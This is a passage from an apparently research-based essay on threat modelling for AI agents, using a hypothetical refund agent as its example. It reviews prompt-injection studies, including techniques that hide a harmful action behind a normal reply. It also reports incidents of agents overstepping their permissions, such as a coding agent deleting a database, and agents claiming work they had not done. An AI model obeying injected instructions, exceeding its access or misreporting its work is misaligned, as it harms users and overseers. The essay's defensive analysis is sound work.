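The shop's diagram is weakest in the top left corner, where a filter is the only control between a hidden instruction and a refund request. The warehouse scan is much stronger, but it depends on the payment software and the warehouse, which may belong to two other teams. A bow-tie diagram has no standard place to name the owner of a control. The IBM interviews suggest adding one, because otherwise the refund team could finish the diagram and assume somebody else will build the scan.

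The product manager also has to decide whether the scan is worth the delay for customers who have nothing to return.

The method does little to help teams find harms. The IBM developers began with a risk they had already tried to reduce, and a team that has never heard of prompt injection would leave that row out.

### New York City Cyber Command

Few studies of threat modelling have checked whether anyone fixed the problems it identified. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues did so in *The Battle for New York*, a study at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. Twenty-five of its staff learned a method called Center of Gravity in 2017. Eighteen were technicians, such as security engineers and network administrators, and the rest included managers and support staff. None of the 25 had applied a threat modelling framework before.

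The method comes from military planning. Each person names the one asset that everything else in their job depends on, works out what that asset needs to function, identifies what could take those things away, and finally plans how to prevent that. After a one-hour class, participants took an average of 37 minutes to do the analysis for their own jobs.

Together they proposed 147 measures. They considered 33% of these new and 31% improvements on existing defences, while the city already had the rest. Two of the organisation's leaders judged 16 of the 25 plans detailed enough to carry out immediately. Within about a week, six participants had set up a board of urgent priorities on a meeting-room wall, with work divided into two-week rounds. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 participants said they had put at least one of their own measures into practice.

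The researchers then examined 120 days of logs and reports for three of the new defences:

- Technicians installed 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had been monitoring. The sensors picked up 541 intrusion attempts.
- The city added a second login step to 80 accounts. It stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
- Outside researchers spent 24 hours looking for flaws in a city website, in a trial of a programme that rewards such finds. They reported three that the city hadn't known about.

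These figures show that the defences worked, but not how much threat modelling contributed. The study had no comparison group, and the city might have added some of these defences anyway, or after an ordinary meeting about what to improve.

The measures were also well known. Security engineers know about second login steps, and the city followed the usual security standards, yet these accounts didn't have one. The exercise may have helped mainly by putting familiar ideas on a wall with a deadline. But twelve of the 25 said they had recognised a capability, requirement or weakness they had never considered. One non-technical member of the support staff realised what could happen because a wiki and a shared drive had wide-open permissions.

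### Dutch organisations

Follow-up was much less reliable at the organisations studied in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations in fields such as finance, transport and energy. These organisations usually left development teams to act on the threat modeling results, and security teams stepped in only for some severe problems. Otherwise, follow-up depended on the development team and its product owner, who sets the team's priorities. One interviewee said their product owner "doesn't think that's exciting enough right now".

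The specialists didn't think developers were indifferent to security. They thought developers had too many other things to do, and they described several further obstacles:

- Some sessions took place so late that the application was already finished or in use, and the team could no longer change much.
- If another company ran the software, a fix could require a support ticket, long email exchanges and phone calls.
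- Teams interpreted the same report differently, or assumed that another team would deal with a problem.

Most of the specialists opposed making threat modelling compulsory. They expected teams to treat it as a formality and lose interest, and one feared that people would stop writing problems down. Automatically listing more threats might not help either. One specialist had considered having a tool open a ticket for every threat and imagined ending up with ten thousand tickets.

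In one successful case, threat modelling during a purchase later prevented a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand money. Specialists who attacked a finished system with permission also tended to find problems that teams had left unfixed, which gave the teams another chance to fix them.

The contrast with New York may be due to who could act. The New York staff analysed their own work, defending systems was their job, and their leaders followed progress on the board. In the Dutch organisations, security specialists helped development teams whose main job was something else. But the studies also asked different people. The Dutch researchers didn't interview the product owners, who might have said they were dealing with something more urgent. They also heard only from organisations that still did threat modelling, not from any that had given it up.

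### Is it harder to find harms or to fix them?

If acting on a problem is harder than noticing it, a better deck of cards won't help much. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case that acting is harder. The researchers surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. The engineers often saw a problem but couldn't get it resolved, because they feared for their jobs or visas or because the company benefited from what worried them.

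How a concern fared depended heavily on what it was about. When one engineer reported a safety bug in software for construction cranes, the company investigated and found a data entry error. Another suggested making a virtual reality product usable with one hand and was told that nobody had asked for it. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in complaining, since the objection was to the business itself. Widder and colleagues conclude that efforts to improve ethics in technology should do less to help people spot problems and more to help them gain the power to fix them.

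However, these studies recruited people who already had concerns. Lee and colleagues chose developers who had worked on risks, and the Dutch specialists were mostly threat modelling enthusiasts. People can't explain in an interview why they failed to fix a problem they never noticed, so all three studies were bound to make acting on problems look harder than noticing them. The experiments in which teams missed more than half of the valid threats have the opposite bias, because hardly any of them looked at what happened to the threats teams found.

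Some developers do need help finding harms. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with a small company whose system uses language models to process customers' emails, much like the refund agent, and to write market reports. The researchers applied three threat modelling methods to the system, then asked seven of its developers to read the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services.

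The same team also said it would need checklists, a short training session, clear ownership and a link to its task-tracking software to take action. Its members had only read a report, so the study can't show whether they fixed anything.

A team can fix only the threats it has found and has time for. Suppose the refund agent has 20 valid threats, the team finds 8, and the developers have time to fix 4. A method that finds 16 would still leave 16 unfixed, though the longer list may let the team choose more serious ones to fix. Giving the developers twice as much time would leave 12, but the team would then have nothing left to fix until it found more. It therefore makes sense for a team with a long backlog to fix those threats before looking for more.

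Whether noticing a harm or acting on it is harder probably also depends on who suffers. When a hidden instruction triggers a refund, the shop loses money, so the main difficulty is finding the problem. Once somebody points it out, the shop has every reason to fix it. When customers cannot reach a person, the shop saves on wages, so the team may know about the problem from the first week and still do nothing, and another card about it won't make them act.

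This is a good reason for product managers to do the exercise themselves. In the Dutch organisations, the results could stall with the person who set the priorities. At the shop, that person would take part in the exercise and could change the design while it is still a sketch. None of these studies tested whether that happens, and a product manager with a launch date may be the person least willing to add a week of work.

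## Whether the methods bring out tool misuse and injected instructions

None of the experiments on threat modelling involved an AI agent. Nobody appears to have published the trial needed to show which method suits AI agents, in which people without security training are given an agent's design and researchers count how many of its particular risks they find with each method. The evidence on tool misuse and prompt injection is therefore indirect, drawn from records of agent failures, tests of models and users under attack, and the wording of the methods.

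In the closest study, *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 tasks from ordinary jobs. Its prompt described how agents, their goals, their surroundings and the people near them can affect each other. Forty-five workers judged 450 of the scenarios for their own jobs and rated them 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. So this kind of description can prompt sensible ideas, at least from a model. But the workers only judged what the model had written, so the study can't show which risks they would have identified on their own.

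The largest group of scenarios, at 31%, was about agents that simply do the wrong thing. Real incidents look similar.

### How agents have failed so far

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents in which an agent failed someone who used or encountered it. They searched 3,754 records from two public databases for cases involving agents, then excluded those in which nothing had gone wrong or the problem was not the agent's behavior, as in a dispute over training data.

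They use the word "agent" broadly. In 453 of the incidents, a person took part in each step, as with a chatbot or a voice assistant. The other 242, in which the system took the lead, are closer to the refund agent. Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 types, and one incident could count under several:

| Type of failure | What it means | All incidents (695) | System took the lead (242) |
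|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent does more, or reaches further, than the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| No timely intervention | People see the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects something else | 152 | 38 |
| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
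| Overextension of delegated authority | Access for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or whom it speaks for | 88 | 25 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo the damage or put it right | 42 | 20 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or reach a human fails | 42 | 17 |
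| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent gradually moves away from its role | 56 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent too much | 54 | 5 |

Many of these incidents are tool misuse without an attacker. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A coding agent from Cursor deleted a company's main database and the backups in about nine seconds, using a credential that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed deletion. A product team could find this kind of excess permission in an afternoon if it thought to check what else the credential allowed.

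None of the 12 types is about prompt injection, because they describe what people could see, stop or undo, not what caused the failure. Attacks therefore appear under several types. In one case, someone used a request that read like routine administration to get a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records, and the researchers use it to illustrate "no timely intervention". They put an office vending business run by a Claude agent under "drift". Over three weeks, customers persuaded the agent to cut prices to zero and give away stock, until the business went broke. The customers did this without hiding any text, so a shop whose agent reads complaints has reason to worry.

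The totals therefore can't show how many failures were attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that they also can't show how often each type happens, because journalists and databases record some failures far more than others.

The researchers suggest that teams go through the 12 types while designing a product. For each type, the team asks questions such as what people can see while the agent works, how long they have before an action takes effect, whether they can undo it, and what the agent carries into its next task. The question about time could be very useful at the shop, because if the payment software held each refund for an hour, it could cancel the second of two identical refunds before any money left. Nobody has tested whether teams find more harms this way.

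Users' complaints show a similar pattern. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents handling tasks in ways their users didn't expect. The model flagged 4,367 posts, but it missed about a third of the failures when checked against human readers. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories. Agents exceeded their authority, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or used up time and computing power without making progress.

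They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. Running without making progress was among the most common failures the users had experienced, and leaking sensitive information was the rarest. The users also thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. If the shop's team members listed what had gone wrong when they used agents themselves, they would probably mention a lot of wasted time and few leaks.

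Both collections depend on somebody noticing a failure and writing about it, so they are reasonable sources for obvious failures such as a deleted database but are likely to miss attacks that leave no trace.

### Where votes and incidents disagree

In announcing its 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' judgment against thousands of real incidents. Votes still determined most of the ranking, but the incidents had some influence for the first time. Invicti, a security company, quotes the report on the list as saying that the disagreements "taught us more than the agreements did".

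The biggest disagreement was about prompt injection, which ranked first even though it would have missed the top ten based on incidents alone. Misinformation, by contrast, was one of the most common risks in the incident data, Infosecurity Magazine reports, but it only rose from ninth place to seventh. Invicti thinks many voters still judge misinformation by how people used language models in the past.

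Votes and incidents matched much more closely on "excessive agency", which rose from sixth place to third. The term covers tools an application doesn't need, permissions that are too wide, and actions it can take without asking. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the OWASP project, says the experts' views match the record most clearly on this risk.

A product team that relied on incidents would worry about tools and permissions but could easily overlook injected instructions. This matters less because some of the same controls help with both. A team that reads about the egg incident might require approval for large refunds, which would also limit what a hidden instruction could achieve.

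But a team that thinks only of accidents may choose a control that doesn't stop an attacker. For example, payment software that only rejects a second refund for the same order will still pay the first refund for a lamp that the customer kept.

Recorded injections may be rare because teams prevent most attacks, because few attackers have tried, or because some attacks succeed without anyone noticing.

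### Attacks that leave a normal reply

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that tested whether attacks on agents can succeed without leaving a sign. In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent partway through an ordinary task was about to read something the attacker controlled, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. In 32 of them, the attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and then give a final reply that hid it. In the other nine, attacks were judged only on the action or only on the reply.

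In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. One email looks like marketing but contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. At least some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. The reported results exclude four practice scenarios. In 13 of the remaining 37, at least one attack succeeded even against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools for work such as online shopping and finance, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

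These rates don't predict how often attacks on the refund agent would succeed. Dziemian and colleagues call them an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the competition. When the researchers repeated 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, since some of the attacks were included because they had already worked on it.

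A low success rate is still a problem for an agent that accepts email from anyone. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who sent 200 different emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the shop, an attacker could do this in an evening and take up to $100. The total taken would be much higher if the attacker shared the email that worked.

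The harmful actions in the competition were close to the agent's normal job, which helps explain why a product team might not foresee such attacks. For example, an agent that handles email marked an email as read. The same would be true at the shop, where a fraudulent refund looks exactly like an honest one in the payment records.

The successful texts also often didn't look like commands. The method with the highest success rate, 4.3%, imitated the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already decided to take the action. Another presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel, and versions of this text with only small changes worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who expects an injection to read "ignore your previous instructions" would probably not recognise either. A team can still design against attacks it wouldn't recognise, as long as it knows that text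 from outside can steer the agent.

Whereas the competition tested models, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would notice a compromised agent. The researchers recruited 303 participants online and asked each to do three realistic tasks with an agent's help, such as choosing a job applicant or answering emails. The researchers had compromised every agent. In the hiring task, one applicant's CV contained hidden text that changed the ranking. In the email task, a malicious message made the agent reply with private information and then delete the evidence. Afterwards, the participants answered neutral questions about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

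Very few people noticed the attack. Among those who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something odd and 2.7% could say what the attack was. A reminder next to every reply raised the share who noticed something odd to 20%. When an alert interrupted the task whenever the output was suspicious, 25% noticed something odd and 17.2% identified the attack.

The paper's summary applies the 2.7% to users in general, but the detailed results give it for the group with the weakest warning. The results also give that group's size as 101 people in one place and 183 in another, so the percentages are approximate, though they are low enough that the imprecision hardly matters.

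It matters more that the participants were users trying to finish a task, not designers, and that nobody had asked them to look for threats. A product team that asks "What can go wrong?" has a big advantage over them. The result is most relevant to a team that tries out a prototype without asking that question. If most people can't spot an attack while it is happening to them, that team won't learn much about injection from a week of sensible replies from the prototype.

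Technical knowledge didn't seem to help. With the general warning, people with advanced IT or coding experience noticed 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the others. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox", though the gap is under three percentage points. Still, the result gives no reason to think that having a developer present is enough.

### The five harms, method by method

Nobody has counted what teams find in an agent's design, so the next best evidence is what the methods' prompts cover. The table below compares the main prompts of seven methods with the five harms from the refund agent. It also includes the 12 types of failure, which a team could use as a checklist. "Names" means that the wording describes the problem well enough for a reader to recognise it in their own product. "Hints" means that the wording mentions a broader or similar problem, and "Omits" means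 that it does neither.

| Method | Hidden instruction triggers a refund | One customer's data reaches another | Timeout causes a double refund | False note distorts later cases | Customers can't reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Cards | Hints | Hints | Hints | Omits | Omits |
| Persona non grata | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| STRIDE | Hints | Names | Omits | Hints | Omits |
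| Lethal trifecta | Hints | Hints | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Rule of Two | Names | Hints | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Names | Names | Hints | Names | Omits |
| Human oversight card | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Hints |
| The 12 types from Wang and colleagues | Hints | Hints | Hints | Hints | Names |

Some of these marks are debatable. The Security Cards are marked as hinting at the hidden instruction because they mention manipulating an employee, which is a similar trick. Someone could also argue that "denial of service" hints at customers who can't reach a person. The table omits RiskLens, Farsight and Auspex because they produce a different list for every product.

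The table shows which harms each method prompts teams to consider, not which harms teams find. Persona non grata prompts for none of the five, because its template asks only for a villain's motives, goals, skills and misuse cases. Yet Rita, the invented reseller, had a paragraph from a forum that was supposed to make support agents pay out, which is very close to the first harm. Teams can also miss threats they are prompted with. Scandariato's students had a book listing the threats and still missed about two-thirds of them.

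In the table, only the Rule of Two and the OWASP list name the hidden instruction, so a team using another method would have to supply it. Both are recent and written specifically for agents, and the Agentic AI card suit draws on the OWASP list. The older security methods can cover the attack, but only if the user already knows about it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, likewise argue that conventional methods leave AI systems open to prompt injection, and they adapt STRIDE to cover it. In a test on one chatbot, their assessment helped cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to 15%. This suggests the fixes worked, but it doesn't show whether a beginner would find more threats with STRIDE-AI than with the original STRIDE.

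No method in the table mentions the double refund. The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework comes closer because its register includes failures of a tool or resource, but it isn't specific about repeated payments. The gap is odd because recorded incidents include many agents that misused their tools by accident and hardly any cases of injection, yet the newest methods are most specific about injection. Those methods were written mostly by security specialists who were trying to stop attackers.

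The harm-centred methods don't fill this gap either. The human oversight card might lead a team to ask who would notice a wrong payment. AI LEGO's checklist doesn't mention tools. A team could use both a harm-centred method and a security method, cover almost every row of a risk register, and still not ask what happens when the payment company responds late.

### Is a better card enough?

A team might miss tool misuse and injected instructions because it doesn't have the words for them. If so, the fix is easy, since somebody can write a card that names them. But the team might also know the words and not understand how an instruction can reach an agent through data, in which case it would need a diagram or a demonstration.

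Some evidence supports the first explanation. Experienced users in the study by Mittal and colleagues often could not recall failures without help, and concrete scenarios helped them remember. One developer interviewed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues called prompt injection an eye-opener after just reading a report about it. Even security staff may need this kind of help. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), researchers interviewed people who monitor companies for attacks. After the participants had raised their own concerns, the researchers introduced five risks specific to language models, because security experts might not have had them in mind. This was a precaution, not a finding that the participants had overlooked those risks.

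A lack of words for the harm explains especially well why teams miss accidents with tools. Everyone at the shop knows what a double payment is, and a developer who has worked with payment services has probably seen one. The team only needs a card with the question "What happens if this tool fails, answers late or runs twice?" A second card could have a question about what else each credential allows. Either question would have been worth asking before the coding agent deleted the database.

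Injected instructions are harder to bring out. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that injection is a family of attacks, because the danger depends on the user's task and the surrounding system as well as on the injected text. The paper classifies injections along nine dimensions and uses these to describe six documented attacks, which differ in ways that the label "injection" can hide.

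A customer emails the refund agent, "This order qualifies for a refund without a return." The agent should treat this as a claim and check it. If the agent copies the sentence into its notes, it may treat the claim as a fact the next time the customer writes. If the sentence appears in a message from the parcel company, the agent may take it for the result of an inspection. The words are the same in all three places, so a team can't find the threat by looking for suspicious words. It has to know where the text came from, where it goes and what the agent can do after reading it.

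A plain card that reads "Text in an email can act as an instruction to the agent" would lead someone on the team to think of the direct route from an email to the refund tool. It is less likely to reveal the slower route through a stored note, which is much easier to see in a drawing.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with alerts, which are a little like cards in that they tell people to look for a problem without finding it for them. In the web search task, where the answer was easy to check, the share of people who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the general warning to 50% with the alert. In the email task, where checking took more work, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The groups were small and the comparison with design work is loose, but the results fit the idea that a prompt helps much more when people can check the answer quickly than when they have to trace what happened.

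Neither explanation has been properly tested, but both probably apply. Lacking the vocabulary would explain why a team never mentions injection, but not why a team that has heard of it still treats stored notes as trustworthy.

A demonstration might help with the second problem. In Li's study, more than 90% of the people who saw either of the stronger warnings and noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. The study didn't test whether they could spot the next attack, and people who noticed one may also have been more cautious to begin with. Similarly, users in Mittal and colleagues' study thought a failure was easier to notice if they had experienced it themselves.

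The obvious way to demonstrate injection is to email a test copy of the refund agent and try to trick it into paying. If it pays, the team will quickly understand injection. But it may well refuse, as the best model in the competition resisted 99.5% of attempts, many of them by skilled attackers. After five failed attempts, a designer could easily conclude that the agent is safe.

A team would do better to assume that an injected instruction has already fooled the model. A developer can send the refund request directly to the software that runs the tools, just as the model would if it had obeyed an attacker. If the payment goes through, the model was the only safeguard. If the software holds the payment until the warehouse scans a return, the team has seen a control work without having to write an email that fools the model.

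The same exercise works for accidents, since the developer can send the request twice. It needs a test version of the payment system, so a team can't do it while the agent is only a sketch. At that stage, someone can point to the refund tool in the diagram and ask what would stop an improper payment if the model requested one. This still misses customers who can't reach a person, because the agent never calls a tool in their case.
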